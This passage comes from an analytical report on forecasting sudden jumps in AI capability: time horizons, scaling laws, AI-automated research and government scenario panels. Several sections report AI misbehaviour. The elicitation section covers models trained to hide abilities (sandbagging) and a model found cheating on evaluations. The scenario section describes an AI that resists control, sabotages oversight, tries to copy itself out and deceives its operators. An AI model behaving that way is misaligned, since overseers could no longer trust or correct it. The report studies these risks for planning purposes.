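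Some of this gap may come from whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. METR's times mostly describe people new to the project, so a two-hour METR task might take an insider between 7 and 24 minutes. But this would change only the length of the horizons, not how fast they grow, and Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's trend is therefore a better warning of self-contained technical feats, such as finding a software flaw, than of the automation of whole jobs.

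### Scaling laws

A developer can predict part of a model's performance before training it. Scaling laws relate the computing power used in training (compute) to the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of text. A common form is L = E + k × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and k and α come from fitting the curve to smaller models. Values that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 imply an α of about 0.15 when a developer balances model size and data well. With that α, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above E.

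In a 2023 technical report, OpenAI said it had used this method to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the success rate on a subset of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth. The second prediction is more useful to a planner but harder to make, because it needs another curve relating loss or compute to success on the task. Such predictions can fail when a trend reverses. On one reasoning test in the report, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did better.

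Forecasts from the loss curve give the developer notice from before the main training run until release, usually several months. Outsiders get that notice only if the developer shares its forecasts. The loss curve also covers only the first stage of training. Developers later train models to reason and use tools, which can add abilities the curve did not predict.

Outsiders can work around their lack of access by pooling data from many public models, as Ruan and colleagues did in 2024 with about a hundred. They first reduced the models' scores on standard benchmarks to a few underlying measures of ability. Within each family of models, those measures rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, although some families used compute more efficiently than others. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve from the measures to success on a harder task. Using data from weaker models, they could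 predict how well stronger ones would do, including GPT-4 on agent tasks.

A small forecast in April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), applied a similar idea to time horizons. It related pooled benchmark scores to METR's horizons for 19 models. Among the 14 reasoning models, the scores accounted for almost 98% of the variation. The fitted line predicted a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos Preview, and a month later METR estimated at least 16. This is weak support for the method, because METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours would have fitted many other guesses, including 12 hours, the horizon of Opus 4.6. The forecast also needed scores from a finished model, so it gave only about a month's notice of METR's result.

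Combining benchmarks into one index can also hide the skill that matters. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. An official worried about cyberattacks who followed only the overall index might have watched the wrong model.

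### Early signals of a missing ability

Testers can look for signs of an ability before any model fully has it. They can test each step separately, as in the ten-step example, or give partial credit, for instance by counting how many stages of a simulated break-in a model completes. Good results on separate steps can mislead, because a model that can do each step alone may still lose track when it has to combine them.

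Repeated attempts can expose a skill that a model has but rarely shows. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the six attempts METR normally makes have only a 26% chance of producing at least one success, assuming they are independent. For a skill that works once in a thousand tries, testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is practical only if a computer can check the answers with little compute.

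A model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent given a task's length, all of a model's runs on the same task would have the same result about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happened 83% of the time. So for many tasks that a model fails, further attempts would probably fail too. Tasks with mixed results deserve the closest attention, since a modest improvement could make the next model succeed on them regularly.

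Another approach is to train a small model on the task and see how soon the ability appears. Snell and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning (further training) small open models on varying numbers of examples. The more examples they used, the weaker the models in which the ability appeared. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back towards zero examples to predict when a model would show the ability without fine-tuning.

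"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" describes a method that fine-tunes small models on a task to predict whether larger models will be able to do it without fine-tuning. The paper checks the method on four tests that larger models could already do, including school mathematics problems and a broad multiple-choice exam. In some cases, the method correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That gives up to a year's notice if developers quadruple their training compute every year, or up to six months' if they quadruple it every six months.

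The experiment is encouraging for skills that people can already teach by example, but it involved short questions and did not show that the method works for projects lasting days. For a dangerous skill, testers would also have to collect examples and train a model to be more dangerous, so they would need secure facilities. They could not do this for an entirely new method of attack, because there would be no examples to collect.

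### Abilities that tests fail to elicit

All these methods can miss abilities a model already has. If the first testers use weak prompts or poor tools, a later group with better ones will see what looks like a jump. With a doubling time of 131 days, a tool that doubles an existing model's time horizon adds 131 days of apparent progress as soon as someone releases it.

METR tries to prevent this by first working on a small development set of tasks. Its staff use these tasks to choose the software that connects the model to its tools, and to fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger set, so that they don't tune the set-up to the final test. Afterwards they check whether the model ran out of tokens or cheated. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not test every notable model.

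The choice of testing software can affect results even among careful testers. When METR switched software, GPT-4o's measured horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, equal to nearly three months of progress at the 131-day doubling time. On the enlarged suite the gap was only about a minute, and METR considers the switch a minor cause of the changes in its estimates. Outside attackers may search much longer for a good set-up than a tester with two weeks. A monitoring body can allow for this by testing important models again after release.

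A model that recognises a test may also hold back on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this in 2024 by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought the ability back without the password. This is good evidence that further training can uncover a hidden ability, but the researchers had trained the models to hide it. A capable model might hide an ability in ways that resist such training, and testers may not know which ability to demonstrate.

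Before GPT-5's release, METR checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that this was unlikely, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The same review found many cases of cheating, which would have made the model look more capable than it was. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR's conclusion depends on OpenAI answering honestly and on the written reasoning showing what the model is doing. Outside testers who see only the final answers cannot repeat the check.

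### Compute and investment

Compute gives the earliest notice because developers often have to find sites, secure electricity and order chips a year or more before they train a model. Sarma and colleagues regard computing trends as useful because they follow from the economics of hardware, and investment as useful because it reflects the judgment of informed people who stand to lose money. A sharp rise in either is a reason to expect more capable models and to start preparations that take years.

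Neither measurement shows which ability will arrive or exactly when. The one-off gain from reasoning models came mainly from a new way of training, and nobody could have predicted its date by counting chips. A further problem is that developers need less compute over time to get the same result. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, developers need an eighth as much compute after two years.

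More efficient training weakens any fixed limit on compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, a developer could match a model at that limit two years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below the limit, but it then needs other evidence of what they can do.

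Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals, and warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if very powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s. Combining signals helps only if they fail in different ways. In Donahue's data, pooled benchmark scores and METR's horizons rose almost in step, so a planner who already follows one learns little by adding the other. Investment may not be fully independent either, since Nguyen and Fithian suspect that METR's chart has helped persuade investors. A planner worried about one danger would do better to combine compute, which gives long notice, with repeated tests of the steps that lead to that danger.

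| Method | Notice | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Months, if the trend holds | Thousands of hours of human work to build, then one to two weeks per model | Work that is messy or longer than the test's tasks |
| Scaling laws | From before the main training run until release | A series of smaller training runs, which outsiders rarely see | Abilities added in later training |
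| Pooled public models | Weeks for a finished model, longer if compute plans are known | Low, using published scores | Skills that depart from the general trend |
| Component tasks and partial credit | Possibly several releases | Expert time to identify and test the steps | Steps that nobody has thought of |
| Repeated attempts | Perhaps one release | Up to thousands of runs per task | Tasks the model cannot yet do at all |
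| Fine-tuning smaller models | Up to a fourfold rise in compute, in some cases | Training examples and access to the models | Skills for which no examples exist |
| Compute and investment | A year or more | Low if companies disclose their plans | Which ability will appear, and gains from better methods |

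## Could AI doing AI research cause a jump?

Most AI forecasting methods extend trends that human researchers produced. Those trends could break if AI systems took over much of the research. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. If it goes far enough, each improved model could speed up the next improvement, a process often called recursive self-improvement.

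### The feedback loop

A developer starts with a model that can do part of a researcher's job, such as writing the code for an experiment. The developer's staff can then try more ideas each week, and some of those ideas let them get the same performance from less compute. The developer uses these ideas to build its next model, which is more capable or needs less compute to run, so the same chips can do more AI research or better research. The new model takes over more of the research and finds further improvements.

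The loop could turn quickly because it needs no new hardware. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, while a better training method may go into use within weeks. A simple model from the economics of research therefore holds compute fixed:

dA/dt = S^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and S is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing by A gives efficiency's growth rate, S^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and effort stays constant, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 29%.

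If AI does all the research, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates when r = λ/β is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. For illustration, the first doubling in the table takes six months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
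|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 11 months | 84 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 3 months | 45 months |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.66 | 4 days | 17 months |

An r slightly above 1 does not produce a sudden jump. At r = 1.2, software efficiency has to double ten times, to a thousand times its starting level, before the pace of progress doubles. At r = 3, the formula reaches infinity in under 18 months, so it must stop applying before then, as software approaches whatever limit the hardware sets.

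The switch to AI researchers could also cause a jump by itself, even if r is below 1. If automation raised research effort tenfold within a few months, the growth rate would rise about fourfold with λ at 0.6, or two and a half times with λ at 0.4. The speedup would then fade if r is below 1, but several years of progress might happen in one year first.

### The case for acceleration

Researchers estimate r from past software by comparing how fast programs improved with how fast the effort behind them grew. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Similar estimates for image recognition are nearer 1.4. For AI research, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation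 would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

Their argument rests on more than running extra copies. A better model may also be a better researcher, and one excellent researcher may find things that a hundred mediocre ones miss. AI researchers can work without breaks, and a developer can give all of them a new skill at once by updating the model. Human research teams had none of these advantages, so the historical figures may understate what automated research could do.

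But the historical range runs from well below 1 to well above it, and the middle value is close to 1. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore reverse the conclusion.

### Bottlenecks

The most important objection is that research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. In the past, developers added researchers and chips at the same time, so historical estimates of r attribute some of the chips' contribution to labour. If the two contributed equally and the supply of chips then stopped growing, only half of the exponent λ would apply to extra labour. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

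People who expect acceleration reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. That is true if lessons from small experiments carry over to the largest models. If researchers have to test ideas at full scale, each test still occupies a large part of the developer's chips, however efficient the software becomes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives some support to the view that full-scale tests are needed. It found that most past efficiency gains came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, which small experiments may fail to reveal.

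In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI developers between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well labour can replace compute, a measure economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, limited compute caps output. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, even unlimited labour only doubles output. Whitfill and Wu's main estimate was 2.58, but it fell to about zero when they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. Whether the data suggest a compute bottleneck therefore depends on whether research progress requires frontier-scale experiments.

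Diminishing returns, which the model represents with β, are a separate obstacle. They matter most after a burst of progress, because researchers use up the easy ideas faster. A developer then needs even more research effort to maintain the new pace.

Work that AI cannot yet do also limits the speedup. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1−f) + f/s) times as fast. When AI does 80% of the work instantly, the job goes five times as fast, because people still have to do the other 20%. At 95%, the limit is 20 times. A model that learns to do the last few tasks could therefore produce a sharper change than all the models before it. As in the ten-step problem, AI may improve smoothly at each part of the work while the whole job speeds up only late.

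### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, whose members have revised their forecast dates several times. The model starts with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It extends METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute a developer would need to build an automated coder, an AI system that could replace the developer's entire coding staff.

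At each moment, the model combines human and AI coding labour, then uses this total and the available compute to estimate how many experiments the developer can run. The formula limits how far extra coders can make up for scarce chips. The model multiplies the number of experiments by "research taste", the skill of choosing useful experiments and drawing the right lessons from them, to get research effort. Research effort raises software efficiency, but by less and less as ideas become harder to find. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which improves the AI coders and their taste, and the calculation repeats. The modellers run the whole simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

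Once AI does all the coding, more coding labour adds little because chips limit the number of experiments. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends mainly on research taste. Suppose each doubling of efficiency multiplies taste by 2^m while the number of experiments stays fixed. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, which means taste has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. The model is useful because it separates questions that people can investigate one at a time. Its predicted dates are less reliable because, when the modellers chose their range for m, there was little data on how AI taste improves.

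Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) have since measured something close to it in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models and 24 experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in coding skill could not decide the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Model efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

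This result weakens the compute objection, because needing fewer than half as many experiments is like having more than twice as many chips. If compute and labour contribute equally, a 2.3-fold gain in compute efficiency would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast. That estimate assumes the developer's own researchers are no better than the recruited experts, who may not have known the tasks as well as a laboratory's staff know their own models. Eight tasks are also weak evidence of how well AI would choose a whole laboratory's research direction. Still, taste was expected to be one of the last human advantages, and the recruited experts had no such advantage on these tasks.

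### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The benchmark data covered unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to run those models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

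Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

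The interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores, but the estimate depends just as much on other choices. Different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

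Reasoning models probably don't explain the speed-up. Epoch AI linked their arrival in 2024 to an earlier acceleration, and METR's baseline already includes most of that period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data on public models alone could still fit a single step at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. But the unreleased models stay above the old trend, so a lasting change looks more likely. Epoch's index covers released models, which may also explain why it had stayed nearly straight until June.

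METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If that guess is right, then without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

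Doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both more training compute and better software, so if compute grows at its old rate, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experimental compute matter equally to software progress, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Diminishing returns raise the figure further, to perhaps ten times.

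Cotra takes this as a sign that progress could soon become extremely fast, and extrapolating naively from it gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. But the calculation is also evidence of strong bottlenecks, since it assumes that ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labour accounts for 70% of software progress instead of half, a two- to threefold gain needs only about 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour, before allowing for diminishing returns.

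Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. METR took no payment, although it received free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

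Readers therefore have to trust METR on the points that matter most for predicting a jump, and they have some reason to. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a large speed-up, and Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

### The August risk report

Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than a factor of two, according to Brinsa. In the same report, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

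Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold.

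The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number. Anthropic reported only whether its best guess was above or below two. It left out how close the guess was to two and that the company thought a higher figure plausible, which planners most needed to know. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

This was METR's second criticism of this kind. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with few respondents and coarse questions. It also overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. The formula for partial automation shows that this is quite possible.

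### Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company in October, although AI was automating some components of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment in the organisation.

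On 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true, although this one sounds like a reversal and Google may well have seen a change in the intervening weeks. As ideas become harder to find, a developer needs more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. AI can supply that effort, and so be a major cause of progress, without making progress faster than before.

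The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend. Kavukcuoglu was explaining a faster launch schedule, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Neither finding has had the outside scrutiny that METR gave Anthropic. The two companies may also differ, in which case a government that examined only one could draw the wrong conclusion about the industry.

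### Code, self-reports and measured progress

At Anthropic in autumn 2026, AI wrote most of the code, staff felt about 12 times as productive, and models improved about twice as fast. These figures measure different things, so they need not match.

The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. If AI makes coding instant, a researcher who spends half their time coding works twice as fast, but one who spends a quarter of it coding works only a third faster. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's time-horizon study, has examined what Anthropic's code output implies about its researchers. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit, so a rise beyond that limit would suggest that AI is speeding up the other work as well. The extra code could also be less useful, because when code takes almost no effort to write,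 people test ideas they would once have skipped, and most of those ideas fail.

Self-reports cover more of the job but are unreliable. In an early-2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. The tools have improved a lot since, and METR thinks they probably do speed programmers up now, but people may still misjudge by how much. The LessWrong user wunan raised this doubt about a November 2025 report from Anthropic, in which heavy users gave a median uplift of two times and a mean above three. The 12-fold figure came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra's estimate of tenfold labour is close to it, but both figures are too uncertain for either to confirm the other.

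People also mean different things by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning, which it calls serial labour acceleration. A fourfold acceleration would be as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Finishing one programming task in a quarter of the time doesn't meet that standard, and even someone who does meet it may still wait days for a training run.

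Measured progress in capability is the most direct evidence of a jump, because a jump is a change in capability. But this evidence arrives late, since a developer has to build the faster-improving models before anyone can see the trend in their scores. Software efficiency at fixed compute, which is the quantity A in the model, should show a change sooner. Anthropic redacted estimates of it, along with other evidence.

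To detect compounding progress, an outside monitor would need to know whether each doubling of efficiency took less time than the last, and how much compute and research labour went into each doubling. A single measurement of growth would not be enough, because progress at twice the old rate could also be a one-off gain that fades, and the two look alike at first.

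## How are expert panels organised to produce scenarios?

Several futures are consistent with the evidence, from AI research that keeps speeding itself up to a burst of progress that soon fades. Governments ask expert panels to narrow these possibilities to a few scenarios that officials can plan for. Experts can contribute knowledge that is not in any public data set. But officials leave out of the plan whatever the experts vote down or call implausible, so a panel's design affects which jumps a government prepares for.

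### Britain's 2023 scenarios

Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, in time for the AI Safety Summit that the country hosted in November. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed, according to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024).

The team first drew up a list of 27 uncertainties from research and workshops, then grouped them into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important to the outcome and hard to predict. These were how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030. On access, for example, large technology companies keep control of the best models at one extreme, while start-ups and open-source developers spread them widely at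 the other.

Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵, or 32, possible futures. The team checked which outcomes could plausibly occur together and cut the list to 13. Experts voted to help choose a final five that were varied and interesting enough to be useful. The team then wrote full stories and replaced the either-or outcomes with scores from 1 to 5.

GO-Science acknowledged that the experts had worked quickly and might have missed some evidence or points of view. It also deliberately left out largely benign futures. The scenarios assume no new action by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would require such action.

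### Checking which outcomes fit together

The team reduced 32 futures to 13 using general morphological analysis, a method the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s for problems with many parts that are hard to quantify. Analysts list the factors, give each a few possible states, and check whether each pair of states could occur together. They then discard every future that contains an incompatible pair.

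The grid below is a simplified example that draws on notes by the Government Office for Science about how capability, adoption and job losses affect one another.

| | Low adoption | High adoption | Few jobs lost | Many jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low adoption | | | Yes | No |
| High adoption | | | Yes | Yes |

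Three factors (capability, adoption and job losses) with two states each give eight possible futures. Ruling out futures that combine many job losses with low capability removes two, and ruling out those that combine many job losses with low adoption also removes two. One future is in both pairs, so the two rules remove three futures and leave five.

Checking pairs of outcomes instead of whole futures saves work only on larger problems. GO-Science had five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each, which gave 40 pairs but only 32 futures. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 15,625 futures but only 375 pairs, few enough for a group to discuss in a day or two.

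The quality of the scenarios depends on the judgments in the cells. When every factor has two states, each "no" removes a quarter of all futures, whether the pair is a contradiction or just seems unlikely. Weak AI could still lead to many job losses if companies laid people off because of what they expected AI to do. One of GO-Science's later scenarios has the lowest capability score and a middling score for job losses, and the "no" in this grid would have removed it. Checking pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three factors combine.

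### The June 2026 revision

GO-Science updated the scenarios in June 2026 with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The team kept its method but rewrote all the evidence. It made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, because AI can be widely used without replacing many workers. It also built the five-point scale into the uncertainties and described the outcome at each end of the scale. These outcomes mark the limits of what the team thought plausible by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The team did not estimate how likely each scenario was, and it again left out British policy.

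The table gives the scores for four of the uncertainties. The two sets use different scales, so their scores are not exactly comparable.

| Year | Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2023 | AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
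| 2023 | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2026 | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2026 | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2026 | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2026 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2026 | Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are rough. For instance, Slow Burn gets 3 for access in its own narrative but 2 in an annex that compares the two sets.

In the Take-Off scenario, AI overtakes human experts in 2029, after automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which gets new systems first. Close allies get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. China has nationalised its AI industry and is catching up. During training, the leading system acquired goals that lead it to resist human control, and its operators did not notice. It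 now controls critical systems and covertly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss the warning because they fear losing the race and the system is good at deceiving them. The economy grows quickly, but unemployment rises above recession levels, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones.

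Officials can use the Take-Off scenario to ask what they would do if the warnings were ambiguous and delay looked harmful. It is less useful for showing why a plan fails, because it combines the fastest progress with the worst safety and the worst cooperation. A plan that fails in Take-Off might be too slow, or might depend on AI systems obeying orders or on foreign governments sharing information. Officials could find out which by repeating the test with one score changed, for example with safety at 4.

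In the revision, GO-Science added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. It is the first scenario in either set with a cooperation score above 3. GO-Science also merged Unpredictable Advanced AI, which had combined the highest capability with the widest access, into Take-Off, where access is narrow. The most open scenario in the 2026 set is now also one of the two with the least capable AI. GO-Science expects very capable AI to be concentrated in a few companies, and it may well be right. But officials would need a different response to a jump in an open model, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, whereas nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded. The new set has no scenario in which they could practise that response.

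### Scenarios by speed and concentration

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, narrowed a much longer list of possible futures to five scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents these scenarios, which differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how concentrated control over it becomes. Progress stalls in "The Plateau" and is steady in "Big AI", where a few private companies dominate. "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race" assume faster progress and more state control, and progress is fastest in "Take-off". Several scenarios branch into two endings.

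The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Its staff turned each into a true-or-false statement with a definition. "Automated AI R&D", for example, is true if AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. The nine statements give 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

The staff then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The centre gives four examples of its rules, which together would cut the 512 combinations to 210. Grouping similar futures and deciding which ones policymakers most needed to see reduced these to about ten storylines.

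The four rules show that this step can involve a lot of judgment that is easy to miss. One rule excluded scenarios with an escalating race between the US and China but no automated AI research, because the staff doubted that governments would treat AI as an urgent matter of national security without that automation. This is a political forecast that could be wrong, since governments could race because of what they expect AI to become. Another rule excluded scenarios in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm. The staff considered these scenarios plausible but thought misuse mattered more to policymakers.

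Under a third rule, the staff excluded as impossible any future in which there is no international agreement, one developer is a year ahead of all others, and America's lead over China is less than a year. These conditions cannot all hold if the leading developer is American. But if a Chinese developer is a year ahead, America's lead is below zero and therefore less than a year, so the rule as written excludes that future too.

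Twenty outside experts reviewed the drafts. The staff had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but reviewers argued that the rivals might settle into a long stand-off, so the published scenario includes both endings.

### A one-day exercise in Ottawa

The Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (May 2023) warned the Canadian government that unexpected leaps in AI capability were likely and could lead to "moments of strategic surprise". On 26 March 2025, the office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day meeting in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives.

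In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, which gives 30 futures. The organisers chose five for the workshop and sent participants a background paper in advance. They favoured extreme futures because these are harder to handle and planners tend to neglect them. Three of the five involve superintelligence. In two of these, people can control it, and the danger comes from whoever is in charge. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think such control is highly unlikely, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

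They left out AI at roughly human level, arguing that superintelligence would follow almost at once. Research on automated AI R&D has not settled whether it would. If progress slows once AI has taken over the research, AI could stay at roughly human level for years, and governments would need a plan for that period.

Experts cannot build scenarios from scratch in a day, so participants mainly worked out what the organisers' scenarios would mean for security. This still produced ideas. For example, the group that discussed a complete stall in AI progress concluded that wider adoption of existing systems alone would transform national security. The format is also cheap enough to repeat whenever a new model changes the outlook.

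| | GO-Science, 2023 | Centre for Future Generations | CIGI and Privy Council Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Over 70 | 20 | About 30 |
| Possible futures at the start | 32 | 512 | 30 |
| Who chose the final set | Staff, helped by an expert vote | Staff, with changes after expert review | Organisers, before the workshop |
| Developers' staff | Industry took part | Excluded | Industry took part, without attribution |

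### Who takes part, and under what rules

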